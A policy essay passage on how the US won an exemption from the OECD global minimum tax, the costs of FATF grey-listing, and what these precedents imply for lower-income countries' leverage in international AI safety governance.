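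Mongolia was on the EU's first list, partly because it had neither applied the BEPS standards nor promised to. The EU removed Mongolia within two months, after it made commitments. The EU does not screen its own members, so Ireland and Luxembourg cannot appear on the list, whatever their tax regimes.

This helps to explain the EU pressure that negotiators described to Corlin Christensen, Hearson and Randriamanalina, since joining the Inclusive Framework was the obvious way to meet the EU's condition on BEPS. It isn't clear from the interviews how many of the 147 members joined for that reason, and a government that joined reluctantly might still take an active part in negotiations. But the number of members is a poor measure of how many governments expected to shape the rules.

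### How American groups won their exemption

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump signed a memorandum declaring that the global tax deal had no force in the United States unless Congress acted. He also told the Treasury to look for foreign taxes that unfairly targeted American companies and to suggest responses.

The memorandum could not protect American companies from top-up tax abroad. Other countries could collect it from a parent company under the income inclusion rule or, as a last resort, from the group's other subsidiaries under the undertaxed profits rule. The United States had not adopted the income inclusion rule, but an American group's intermediate holding company in the Netherlands could still owe tax there under that rule. Under the undertaxed profits rule, other countries could collect top-up tax even on profits made in the United States.

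In May 2025, House Republicans introduced a bill to raise American taxes on companies and investors from countries with such rules, according to ICRICT's *The US Threat to Global Tax Reform*. ICRICT is a commission of economists and former officials that campaigns for corporate tax reform. The idea became section 899 of the president's large tax bill, and the press called it the "revenge tax". The House version would have raised rates by five percentage points a year. A foreign parent that paid 5%, or $500,000, on a $10 million dividend from its American subsidiary would have paid $1 million in the first year of the change.

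The threat worked within weeks. On 28 June, the G7 (2025) announced a "shared understanding" that both rules would fully exclude American groups, on their domestic and foreign profits. Congress dropped section 899, and the G7 called its removal "crucial" to the understanding. The seven governments said they looked forward to discussing the plan with the rest of the Inclusive Framework, but none of the seven was a developing country's. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation, an American think tank often critical of the minimum tax, wrote that "the direction has already been set from the top". He added that emerging economies understood they tended to be "rule takers, not rule makers" even in multilateral institutions.

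The other members still had to agree, and many objected. In July, 28 countries sent the OECD critical comments, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OECD’s ‘Side-by-Side’ Tax Deal for US Critiqued by 28 Countries* (2025). China argued that special treatment for one country violated fair competition. Belgium worried about the system's integrity, and Finland was "still not convinced" that the plan was fair to other countries' companies. New Zealand objected that each country has the right to decide how to tax income earned within its borders. Even Britain, France, Germany and Italy, which had backed the G7 statement, asked Washington for more economic evidence. The article names only nine of the 28 countries, none of them lower-income.

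Estonia and Czechia opposed the side-by-side arrangement until 18 December, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Estonia, Czechia Drop Opposition to Revised Minimum Tax Deal* (2025). Estonia's finance minister had complained that the United States was not applying a system it had helped to start, according to the accounting firm MHA. The Inclusive Framework approved the arrangement on 5 January 2026.

### Which taxes American groups still owe

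The arrangement applies to financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2026. The table compares an American group with a German one. It is based on the OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026), which contains the full rules.

| Tax | German group | American group |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic top-up tax in a host country | Applies | Applies |
| Income inclusion rule, collected from a parent company | Applies | No longer applies |
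| Undertaxed profits rule, collected by other countries | Applies | No longer applies |

The exemption depends on where the group is headquartered, so a German group's American subsidiaries are still subject to both rules. American groups still owe ordinary corporate tax wherever they operate.

The clothing group in the earlier example owed $8 million in top-up tax. If its host country has no domestic top-up tax, Germany can collect the money if the group is German, but no foreign government can collect it if the group is American.

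The United States may collect some of it under its own minimum tax on foreign profits, but that tax has a rate of 12.6–14% and treats a group's foreign profits as a single total. Zorka Milin and Georges give an example in *The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*. A company earns $100 in a country where it pays $20 of tax and another $100 in a tax haven where it pays nothing. Under Pillar Two, which applies the minimum to each country separately, it owes $15 on the haven profit. If a 15% minimum applied to the total instead, the company would owe only $10, because the tax it paid in the first country would partly cover the haven profit.

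This difference matters to a poorer country that wants to attract factories, because a tax holiday may again be worth something to American investors. A country that adopts a domestic top-up tax may again worry about losing those investors to a neighbour without one. Exempting American groups would not solve the problem, because other countries would then stop recognising the tax.

Other countries can apply for the same treatment in 2027 or 2028. To qualify, a country needs a corporate tax rate of at least 20%, a 15% minimum tax on large companies at home and a broad tax on their foreign profits. There must also be no material risk that those companies pay less than 15% overall, at home or abroad. Milin and Georges, writing for the American transparency group FACT Coalition, say that the criteria precisely mirror existing American law and that only the United States has qualified. The rules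 also let countries exclude foreign oil and gas income, as American law does. Most lower-income countries have few multinationals of their own, so they would gain little from qualifying.

The package also gave companies from every country more room to use tax incentives. One new provision lets a group count certain incentives as if they were taxes it had paid, up to a limit. The limit is normally 5.5% of the group's local payroll or of the depreciation of its local buildings and machines, whichever is greater. If payroll sets the limit, a factory that pays 1,000 workers $3,000 a year each can count up to $165,000 of incentives, while one that pays 1,000 workers $50,000 each can count up to $2.75 million. Milin and Georges therefore expect rich countries to benefit most.

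### What the OECD and the objectors saved

The OECD's main defence is that host countries kept the first claim on low-taxed profits. The text supports this, since a country can qualify for the arrangement only if it gives its companies credit for a host's top-up tax, as it would for other foreign taxes. An American company that pays Kenya's top-up tax can therefore deduct it from its American tax bill, within the usual limits.

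American officials had proposed letting host countries count part of a parent company's American tax as if its local subsidiary had paid it, which could have weakened the host's claim. Suppose the clothing group's parent had paid the United States $6 million on its profits in the host country. The group's effective tax rate there would rise from 5% to 11%, and the host's top-up tax would fall from $8 million to $3.2 million. Estonia warned that even an optional version would expose some countries to pressure to adopt it. The final package forbids the practice.

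This is some evidence that objections worked, although they preserved an existing rule and the G7 had already praised domestic top-up taxes in June. The beneficiaries include Kenya and Zimbabwe, but the country on record as objecting is a small, rich EU member.

Abdul Chowdhary of the South Centre was less satisfied. He said in Bloomberg Government's *Countries Rework Minimum Tax to Appease US as Concerns Mount* that any change makes the rules costlier to apply and reduces what countries can collect. He added that developing countries that had already adopted the tax might "think twice about whether they made the right choice".

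The members agreed to review the arrangement by 2029. They will look for unfair advantages and for signs that companies are moving their headquarters or profits to avoid tax. They have promised to act on any substantial problem but have not said how. The Inclusive Framework decides by consensus, so the United States could object to a remedy that hurt its companies.

### Do inclusive rules bind the weak and bend for the strong?

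The best evidence for this view is how other countries responded to two refusals. When Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Sri Lanka rejected the two-pillar deal in 2021, the other countries went ahead without changing it. When the United States rejected part of the same deal in 2025, they rewrote it. The EU's list also supports this view, since the EU uses it to threaten outsiders with penalties for breaking standards but exempts its own members from screening.

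But not all of "the strong" won. China, Germany and France all criticised the exemption, and their companies did not get one. Rich countries have also had to give things up under the BEPS standards. Britain, for example, had to close its low-tax regime for patent income to new entrants in 2016 and replace it with a stricter one.

The minimum tax also leaves weaker countries some freedom. No member has to adopt it, though all must accept that others may apply it. Kenya rejected the deal, remained a member and later adopted only the part that suited it. But Kenya could choose only its own laws, while the United States changed what other countries may do to American companies.

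A less inclusive system also probably would not have restrained the United States any better. Canada withdrew its digital services tax in June 2025 under threat of American tariffs, according to ICRICT, much as Pakistan gave up revenue from its online sales tax in a tariff deal. The Inclusive Framework at least attached conditions to the exemption for American companies. They could lose it if the United States cuts its corporate tax rate below 20%, and the United States has to report major changes to its tax rules within three months.

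Fair Tax Mark's *The global minimum tax is bruised but very much alive and kicking* calls it a "falsehood" that the result was simply a stitch-up between the OECD and the United States, because all 147 members agreed, though reluctantly. But they agreed while the threat of section 899 remained, so their agreement is weak evidence of what they wanted. Ron Estes, a Republican congressman, told Bloomberg Government that section 899 was still "a viable path forward" if other countries tried to "steal our tax base".

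The inference therefore holds in a narrower form. Inclusive tax rules applied to rich and poor countries alike until one state was home to the companies that other states most wanted to tax and could credibly threaten to punish those states for trying. The United States is in a similar position in frontier AI, and China may be too.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

No AI body yet has a blacklist, but *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes something similar: an International AI Organization that would certify countries. To be certified, a country would need laws that meet minimum safety standards and a regulator able to enforce them. Certified countries would refuse to import AI products if any part of the supply chain ran through an uncertified country. They could also stop selling advanced chips and models to uncertified countries.

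The proposal borrows from aviation. The UN's aviation agency audits how well each country oversees its airlines. If American regulators find that a country falls short of the agency's standards, they can ban its airlines from flying to the United States. The agency itself doesn't punish countries, but their airlines need access to large markets, so governments have a strong reason to comply.

Governments might hesitate to punish a trading partner, so Trager and colleagues suggest requiring a country to write the trade restrictions into its own law before it can be certified. Enforcement would then be automatic, and a government would have to make a political effort to avoid it.

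In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) suggest that a partnership of governments and companies could buy or build advanced AI for countries that the market serves badly, and offer access only to those that accept safety rules. They call this speculative, and warn that access alone would do little where people lack training and infrastructure. They also note that a small group of like-minded countries can decide faster, but may find it harder to enlist others later.

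Both proposals came from people at universities and research institutes in rich countries or at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. These people pay real attention to developing countries, but those countries would again be commenting on a design that others had drafted.

### A lower-income country applies for certification

Suppose a lower-income country has no frontier developer but has a data centre with 1,200 advanced chips and a translation company that uses AI to serve clients in Europe. Its government decides to apply.

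The country would first have to pass a licensing law. Trager and colleagues outline licences for large models, for the companies that train them and for data centres. As an example, they suggest covering models trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and data centres with more than 1,000 chips. The country would have nobody to license under the rules for large models, but the operator of its data centre would have to account for its chips, guard against theft and report customers who train frontier models.

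The government might have no one qualified to inspect the data centre. The Organization would offer to inspect it, which is one of the plan's best features for poorer countries, because they would share the cost of a skilled inspectorate. But the country would still have to impose any penalties itself. If inspectors found a serious breach, its regulator would need the legal power and political backing to fine or close what might be the country's only large data centre.

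The country would then have to restrict its own trade. If its hospitals used American models and its schools used Chinese ones, and China remained uncertified, the schools would have to find another supplier because of a dispute between two larger states.

If the country failed the audit or stayed out of the scheme, the data centre could no longer buy chips from certified countries. The translation company could lose its European clients even if its own work was safe, because their supply chain would include an uncertified country.

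The government would have some say in the standards, since Trager and colleagues want countries without frontier developers on the governing board. But they also suggest reserving places for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. They argue that leading states may not take part otherwise, even if this makes the body less equal. The lower-income country might then have a strong reason to comply with the standards but little influence over them, despite its seat on the board.

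Safety would still improve if the scheme worked, since users in the country would have more reason to trust imported models. The country also has much less to regulate than the United States or China. Its main risk is failing the audit because its regulator is small, even though nobody there builds anything dangerous.

Unofficial grades for countries already exist. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses tiers from S down to D for national rules on AI agents, and its criteria for cross-border cooperation include whether a country's compliance reviews or market-access rules cover foreign AI services. These grades carry no penalties, but a cautious company might still consult them when choosing where to do business, as banks have done with an official list.

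### How the grey list hurts poorer countries

Both AI proposals use the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) as one of their models. The G7 created the FATF to fight money laundering, and it now also sets standards against terrorist financing. The FATF has about 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow its standards. Assessors check each country's laws and how well they work. A country with serious weaknesses goes on the grey list if it agrees to fix them, and can go on the black list if it does not cooperate.

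A bank that handles payments from a grey-listed country has to make more checks and faces a greater risk of trouble with its own regulators. Although the list does not require anyone to stop doing business with the country, the bank may decide that the business is not worth the cost. Honest importers and families sending money home then lose the service too.

The best recent estimate of the damage comes from *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, an Inter-American Development Bank working paper by Lagarda and Verastegui (2026). They tried to separate the effect of the listing from the effect of the weaknesses that led to it. One method compared money flows with what a large set of economic data would predict, and another looked for a sudden break on the date of publication.

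After a country was listed, its bank and capital inflows fell by an estimated 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP, or $65–130 million for an economy that produces $5 billion a quarter. The fall was concentrated in emerging and developing economies, and was larger in those more open to trade and foreign capital. When a country left the list, it recovered only 40–70% of the loss, probably because broken banking relationships are slow to rebuild.

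| Evidence | What happened after listing |
|---|---|
| Lagarda and Verastegui, bank and capital inflows | Down 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |
| A machine-learning study of capital inflows | Down 7.6% of GDP on average |
| Payment messages between banks, 2004–2014 | Payments received fell by up to 10%; no linked fall in payments sent |
| Banks' cross-border liabilities, 2010–2015 | Down about 16% |
| Annual data for 126 countries | No consistent effect on total foreign claims |
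| 38 tax havens, 2000–2007 | Little systematic effect |

The three middle estimates of a fall come from *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing*, a summary by the law firm White & Case. The two weaker results come from Lagarda and Verastegui's review of earlier work. The estimates measure different things, so averaging them would be misleading. Lagarda and Verastegui argue that annual data can hide a sudden effect and that banks often react before a listing becomes official, which makes the studies that found no effect less reassuring.

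Maslen (2023), writing for Transparency International, reports that the pressure of grey-listing has led countries to fix weaknesses in their systems. But Lagarda and Verastegui cite researchers who argue that it can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance. Their paper measures money flows and does not test whether money laundering declined, so it cannot show whether the cost was worthwhile.

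Richer countries have also been on the FATF's list, including Monaco, Croatia and the United Arab Emirates. The FATF changed its criteria in 2024 to focus more on wealthier countries with large financial sectors and to give the least developed countries more time. The United States has never been listed, although assessors found in 2016 that it largely failed the standard on identifying companies' real owners. It did well enough on other standards to avoid listing under the usual criteria. Even if it were listed, banks around the world would be unlikely to cut their ties with New York.

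Ho and colleagues point out that many countries that are not full FATF members follow its standards because they see this as in their interest. But that interest can be just a fear of losing access to banks. An AI grey list could work the same way. A chip supplier or model developer that earned little in a listed country might leave even if no government ordered it to.

### Could a host of leading developers exempt itself?

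A government that wanted an exemption for its AI companies could follow the American approach to tax by announcing that its national rules were as good as the international ones, threatening countries that disagreed, and asking for criteria that matched its existing law. It could call the result mutual recognition, which is sometimes a reasonable arrangement.

Many AI laws also offer an easier way to avoid compliance. The EU's AI Act excludes systems made exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and Schwab and colleagues found similar exclusions across the countries they studied. Separate and often unpublished rules govern those systems. Trager and colleagues likewise limit their proposal to civilian AI. A host state could give a powerful model to its security services first and claim the defence exemption, though that claim would be harder to justify if the model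 were released to the public.

Automatic trade penalties are the proposal's main protection against such exemptions. They work best against countries that others can do without. If the United States lost its certification, certified countries would have to bar American models from their hospitals, banks and government offices. Trager and colleagues concede that if a few key markets left, they could set off a cascade in which the strict agreement weakened or collapsed. To avoid that, governments might certify the United States whatever the audit found.

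The recent experience of the UN's maritime agency, another of their models, is a warning. ICRICT reports that the United States threatened trade sanctions against any country that voted for the agency's plan to cut carbon emissions from ships. In October 2025, the members postponed the decision for a year.

An exemption would also do more damage in AI than in tax. Kenya can still collect its own top-up tax from American companies, but it could not replace a pathogen test that the United States had excused American developers from running. For tax, ICRICT proposes "Multilateralism Minus One", in which the other countries carry on without the United States. But an AI safety agreement without the United States would leave out many of the models it was supposed to cover.

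Still, a host state has some reasons to accept limits. A pathogen made with an American model could kill Americans, while a foreign company's low tax bill does them little harm. Trager and colleagues also note that the great powers share an interest in preventing global catastrophes and in keeping dangerous tools away from smaller groups. Rivalry might also help, since neither China nor the United States would be likely to accept tests that exempted only the other's developers. But they could also settle this by exempting both countries' developers.

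Companies sometimes want common rules too, because selling one model under one standard costs less than dealing with dozens of regulators, and a market as large as the EU could use this to put pressure on them. Lower-income countries can't exert that pressure on their own, so they would depend on larger states to refuse an exemption. In the tax talks, the larger states objected for six months before agreeing to an exemption.

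## What lower-income countries can bargain with in AI

A government's bargaining power depends largely on its outside option, meaning what it can do if the talks fail. In tax negotiations, even a very poor country has one, because it can pass its own law taxing business done on its territory. Few countries have an equivalent in frontier AI. Most have to govern models built elsewhere by companies they cannot license, a position Schwab and colleagues describe.

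### Digital services taxes as a threat

A digital services tax takes a small percentage of a foreign company's local revenue, and a government can introduce one without anyone else's agreement. Pakistan, for example, told banks and payment processors to deduct its 5% tax from payments to foreign companies, according to ITIF's *Pakistan's Digital Tax Policy* (2025).

Multinationals dislike these taxes because they owe them even in loss-making years and because each country writes its own rules. If enough countries impose them, a company's home government may prefer to concede some taxing rights in a single agreement. The World Trade Institute (2026) describes Pillar One as this kind of exchange and thinks it may have stalled permanently. The threat of these taxes worked at first, since Pillar One was partly meant to stop them. But dozens of countries were making that threat, and Kenya's tax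 alone would have put little pressure on the US government.

The United States can also make it very expensive for a country to carry out a threat to impose a digital tax. Suppose the tax would raise $20 million, and the country exports $8 billion of clothing to the United States. An extra 1% tariff on that clothing would come to $80 million a year. American importers would pay it at first, but they would then press their suppliers for lower prices or buy elsewhere.

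Several governments have given way:

| Country | What it gave up | When |
|---|---|---|
| India | A 2% levy on foreign e-commerce companies, then a 6% levy on online advertising | 2024 and April 2025 |
| Pakistan | Its 5% tax, for foreign suppliers | From July 2025 |
| Canada | A 3% digital services tax | Announced June 2025, repealed March 2026 |
| Malaysia and Cambodia | The right to tax digital services in ways that discriminate against American companies | October 2025 |

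India dropped the advertising levy during trade talks with Washington, according to a Reuters report carried by Fidelity, *India to scrap digital ad tax, easing US concerns*. Canada dropped its digital tax after President Trump moved to break off trade talks over it, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Canada Officially Rescinds Its Digital Tax As Part of New Budget* (2026). KPMG's *Trade agreements with Cambodia, Malaysia, and Thailand include commitments* (2025) quotes the Malaysian and Cambodian promise not to impose digital taxes that discriminate "in law or in fact". The words "in fact" matter because a tax that covers only very large companies may be neutral on paper and still fall mostly on American ones. Indonesia has made a similar promise, according to the tax consultancy MUC.

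These countries may have gotten something in return. A Pakistani commerce official told Dawn that Pakistan may have gained better access to the American market for other goods, although the terms are secret, and the government kept the power to bring the tax back. So digital taxes have some value as a bargaining chip, but governments have been giving them up separately in exchange for tariff relief, which does nothing to change the international tax rules.

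In June 2026, Trump threatened any country that introduced a digital services tax with a 100% tariff on all its goods, and said this would override existing trade deals. His legal power to do so is uncertain. The Supreme Court struck down his "reciprocal" tariffs in February, and the 10% tariff that replaced them could last only 150 days, according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026). More than a dozen countries still have digital taxes. About half of the OECD's European members have introduced, announced or proposed one, according to CBS News' *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax*. Countries can therefore still bargain by threatening to tax digital services, but this option is mostly open to those rich enough to withstand some retaliation.

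### Market access, data and labour

A country can refuse to let a developer sell a model until it meets certain conditions. This gives the EU real bargaining power, but most lower-income markets are too small for it to work. Okolo and Raji report that only 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet. In a country of 20 million people, that would be 5.4 million internet users. If 2% of them paid $20 a month for an AI model, the developer would earn about $26 million a year there. That is about 0.05% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, and leaving the country would probably be easier than designing a new safety test.

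Recent trade deals limit this power further. *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026), from the technology industry association CCIA, covers ten American agreements, including those with Bangladesh, Cambodia, Guatemala and Jordan. In all ten, the partner promises not to discriminate against American digital services. A law that required tests only for the most capable models would mostly affect American companies, and it is unclear whether a government could defend it as neutral. If the United States thinks Bangladesh has broken its promises and talks fail, it can restore its earlier reciprocal tariff on some or all Bangladeshi goods. Bangladesh has no matching right. The US Supreme Court's ruling may have weakened the tariff penalty.

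American retaliation also extends beyond taxes. In July 2026, Trump said the United States would investigate the EU's trade practices over fines on technology companies that he considered unfair (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*). A lower-income country that fined a frontier developer would have to expect a similar response.

The closest AI equivalent of a digital tax is a rule for organisations that use AI within the country. Kenya can't order an American company to retrain a model, but it can forbid Kenyan banks from letting any model approve loans without a human check. Such rules need no foreign consent. Schwab and colleagues found that the prohibitions in their sample restrict what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what a model can do. Rules on use protect people from bad uses of a model, but they put little pressure on its developer and usually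 take effect only after somebody has misused it.

Workers in lower-income countries label training data and review disturbing material for AI companies. Lean (2026) reports in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* that, in July 2026, two networks of civil society groups from developing countries argued that this labour, along with minerals, land, energy and water, provides the "scaffolding" of the AI economy. Their statement is a strong moral claim, but it doesn't show that anyone can withhold these things without too much harm to themselves. If Kenya required better pay and counselling for data workers, a contractor could move the work to another country unless competing countries passed the same rule.

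Data in local languages is harder to replace. A developer that wants its model to understand Hausa needs Hausa speakers, and few live outside West Africa. But the developer can sell the model everywhere else without them. The data is valuable mostly to people who already want the model to work in Hausa, so it is more useful to a country for contributing expertise than for making threats.

### Minerals, electricity and data-centre sites

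AI chips and the equipment around them need critical minerals, which could give strong leverage to the few countries that dominate the supply of one. Other producers have weak leverage. A country that stopped exporting ore would lose income at once, while its customers could draw on stocks or look for another mine. Malaysia's trade deal with the United States also covers minerals, and the guide to the deal from Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, addresses whether cooperation on critical minerals and rare earths would undermine national policy. But no government appears to have traded minerals for a change in AI safety rules, and a poor government will usually want jobs or a refinery in return before it asks for a testing standard.

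Countries with plenty of electricity have something AI developers want. An American programme with OpenAI, for example, supports data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Norway. Many lower-income countries have too little electricity. In May 2026, according to SAIIA, Kenya suspended a billion-dollar data-centre project that would have drawn a third of the country's generating capacity. Kenya showed that it could refuse, but refusing gives a country little bargaining power if the company can build somewhere with more electricity.

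A host government gains bargaining power once a company has built a data centre, because the company can move its chips but not its buildings and power lines. The government could then raise taxes or demand a share of the computing power. Investors know this and tend to ask for guarantees before they build. The host also depends on foreign suppliers for new chips. Even Cassava Technologies' African "AI factory" runs on hardware from the American company Nvidia, which is also one of Cassava's shareholders.

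### Votes, blocs and a second supplier

Lower-income countries have many votes at the UN, and their approval can make a standard look legitimate. Both matter to governments that want wide support, such as those whose leaders asked UN members to consider a global AI body, or China, which needs members for its organisation in Shanghai. They matter less to the Trump administration, which prefers bilateral deals, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

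Forming a bloc would help most with market access. If 20 countries like the one in the earlier example made the same demand together, the developer would risk losing about $520 million a year, or 1% of its revenue. That might be enough to justify paying for a test in a few more languages. SAIIA wants the BRICS countries to bargain together for chips and to use their development bank to finance shared computing power. Sharing has started on a modest scale. Brazil's national AI plan supports 100 research projects with Latin American and African partners, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026).

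But a powerful state can break up a bloc by making separate offers to its members. Bloomberg Law's *Trade Deals Outweigh Tax Treaties in US Digital Tax Fight* (2025) reports that the United States made its deals with Malaysia, Cambodia and Thailand during an Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) summit in Kuala Lumpur. Malaysia also agreed to consult Washington before signing any digital trade agreement that endangers essential American interests. Its trade minister stressed that it need not ask for approval, according to Malay Mail (2025). Even so, a country that must warn the United States of its plans will find it harder to organise a surprise demand with its neighbours.

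The choice between American and Chinese suppliers is probably the best bargaining tool a lower-income country has when acting alone. Malaysia built its national AI programme on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Singapore chose Alibaba's Qwen over Llama, from the American company Meta. These choices matter to the US government because its official strategy is to spread American AI around the world. A threat to switch to Chinese models is more believable for some uses than for others. In August 2025, American models received about 93% of visits to the main AI websites, compared with 6% for Chinese ones, according to the RAND figures that Lean cites. But Chinese models are downloaded more than American ones. A ministry that runs its own software could switch more easily than ordinary users, who would miss ChatGPT.

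A government can use its choice of suppliers to get a lower price, earlier access or help with a data centre. It is less likely to get a stricter safety standard, because two suppliers competing for a customer may both offer less scrutiny. Trade deals can also narrow the choice. Wong (2025) reports that Malaysia promised to use only communications suppliers that meet agreed security standards, in consultation with the United States.

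Many of the Chinese models are "open-weight", so anyone can download them. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. A downloaded model therefore gives a country a real outside option, and local testers need no permission to study it. But this strengthens the country's position only up to a point, because Chinese companies have begun to keep their best systems to themselves and the country still needs chips to run the models it downloads.

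### When Washington withdrew two models

The United States and China host about 86% of the world's data-centre capacity, while Africa has about 1%. Three American companies control nearly two-thirds of the cloud market. SAIIA argues that countries relying on infrastructure owned elsewhere have only "rented" sovereignty. In June 2026, these countries saw how quickly the owner could cut off access.

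On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered the American developer Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). The government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, and the models stayed offline for 18 days, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

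The dispute was about safety. The government's side said a tester had found a way around Fable's safeguards that would help someone build a cyberweapon. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and that other public models had them too. Foreign governments had no say in who was right, although the order was aimed at their citizens. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days. If a market as large as the EU could not protect its access, Zambia's government could not have done so either.

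The episode also showed some limits on American power. The order also hurt American users and companies, and the government had reason to settle quickly because a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole industry. Other governments now have another reason to seek alternatives. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, reports that 46 countries were already putting public money into about 135 projects to build AI under their own control, but he notes that no country, including the United States, can produce every part of an AI system alone.

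Washington has kept the means to do this again. In August, the administration finished a "voluntary" framework for reviewing frontier models and declined to publish it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress) argues that companies can hardly refuse after what happened to Anthropic. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) notes that it is unclear whether the framework allows developers to share models with foreign governments. Every country that relies on these models is therefore already subject to an unpublished American safety rule.

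### Does rule-taking in AI safety do harm?

A country can be a rule-taker without being worse off. The argument that rule-taking in AI safety harms lower-income countries has three premises:

1. These countries want different things from safety rules than the states that write them.
2. Rules tend to serve the interests of their authors.
3. The costs fall on the countries that were absent.

The claim that countries have different interests in AI is partly true. At the 2025 AI summit in Paris, the American vice-president warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. India's prime minister instead spoke of regions that lack computing power, talent, data and money (Uribe Terán, 2025, *The AI Race*). The African Union's strategy likewise stresses risks that frontier safety rules seldom cover. But all these governments want to prevent terrorists from making a pathogen, so the claim is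 wrong about the gravest dangers.

There is good evidence that rules tend to favour those who write them. Chesterman argues that the design of AI institutions is inseparable from the distribution of power, and the history of tax supports him. Creditor countries wrote treaty models that favoured creditors, and the criteria for the American exemption from the minimum tax matched existing American law. Such rules can still benefit others, since safeguards built into an AI model protect its users everywhere.

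The premise about costs is the weakest. In tax, a dollar one treasury gives up usually goes to another treasury or to a company, whereas in AI safety the developers, most of them American or Chinese, pay for the tests first. Schwab and colleagues also report Leicht's argument that countries without a frontier developer bear AI's disruption but get few of its gains. That may well be right, but the imbalance mostly results from having no AI industry, and a seat on a standards committee would not change it.

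Whether rule-taking harms a country also depends on the alternative. A testing standard written in Paris and San Francisco could leave Malawi better off than having no standard but worse off than having one it had helped write. People who call rule-taking harmful usually compare it with helping to write the rules, while their critics compare it with having no rules.

### Aircraft, shared safety and five exceptions

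The main objection to the argument is that safety is a shared good. When American and European regulators make an aircraft manufacturer fix a faulty part, a passenger in Malawi is safer even though her country had no say in the inspection, and she loses nothing because passengers in Chicago are safer too. If a safety standard for frontier AI prevents a pandemic, everyone benefits in the same way.

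This is persuasive for dangers that threaten everybody. But aircraft are a favourable example, because a fault that brings down a plane in Lilongwe could bring down the same model in Chicago, so the manufacturer has to fix it for everyone. If an AI model fails only in Chichewa, Malawi's main language, people in Chicago may never notice, and their regulator has little reason to look. Governments' interests also diverge on at least five practical questions:

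| Question | What a state with frontier developers may want | What a lower-income country may want |
|---|---|---|
| Access | To keep powerful models from rivals | Early access for its hospitals and cyber-defenders |
| Open weights | To restrict the publication of dangerous models | Models that no foreign government can switch off |
| Compliance cost | Thorough tests, which its large companies can afford | Tests that a small local company can afford |
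| Incident information | To keep reports confidential | Quick warnings, even about small incidents |
| Liability | To protect its companies from foreign claims | Evidence and compensation for people harmed |

The June order shows that access to AI models can itself be a safety issue. It cut off foreign safety institutes and defenders, who use these models to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. Even if the order kept a dangerous tool from some attackers, it left any hospital abroad that relied on those defenders less safe.

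Open weights involve a harder choice, because nobody can recall a published model, which makes it both a useful fallback and dangerous. A lower-income country might be wise to accept a ban on publishing the most hazardous models. It would then have good reason to ask for guaranteed access in exchange, but it can do so only if somebody is negotiating on its behalf.

Suppose a start-up in Nairobi wants to sell a medical model in five countries, each of which requires its own $50,000 test. It would pay $250,000 before it had any customers. If the five countries accepted one common test, it would pay $50,000. Chatham House expects common evaluation methods to help developers in less technologically advanced countries for this reason. A large American company would also save $200,000, but the saving would hardly matter to it, so it has less reason to push for a common test.

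Incident reporting rules can also miss harm in poorer countries. Schwab and colleagues cite research finding that neither California's law nor the EU's has a way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report. If swindlers used the same AI agent to steal $40 from each of 50,000 mobile-money users in Ghana, they would take $2 million, but each theft might be too small to report. The research also found no duty to report near misses, which might be the first warning of such a scheme.

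If a hospital's AI system recommends a fatal dose, a court may need to examine the software to find out why before it can decide who is liable. ERIA, a research institute for Southeast and East Asia, notes that several ASEAN countries have laws that allow or require access to source code for specific public purposes. Yet Malaysia has promised not to compel American companies to transfer proprietary knowledge, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States and Malaysia signed Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. How far that promise would restrict a court or regulator depends on its exceptions, and a country bargaining alone for lower tariffs has little leverage to demand broad ones.

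So the argument holds for only some parts of a safety standard. A lower-income country loses little by letting others write a pathogen test for an AI model, but it can lose a good deal if they also decide who may use the model, who learns about its failures and who pays for the damage.

### Should a small group of states go first?

Supporters of a small group argue that dangerous models will arrive before 193 governments agree on rules, while a few capable states could settle on common tests within months and let others join later. In the book Chesterman reviews, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas describes how small, informal groups of like-minded experts and officials have sometimes settled norms that wider cooperation later built on. Chesterman adds that major changes in global institutions usually follow a crisis. If so, a small group could at least have something ready when one comes. Chatham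 House also thinks smaller coalitions could prevent gridlock at the UN, though it warns that badly managed ones would fragment the rules further.

Countries that joined the OECD/G20 project on base erosion and profit shifting (BEPS) late had to accept everything a smaller group had already settled. The countries that write rules first choose the definitions and thresholds, and companies build their systems around those choices. By the time a lower-income country joins, even a sensible change will impose costs on everyone who has already complied.

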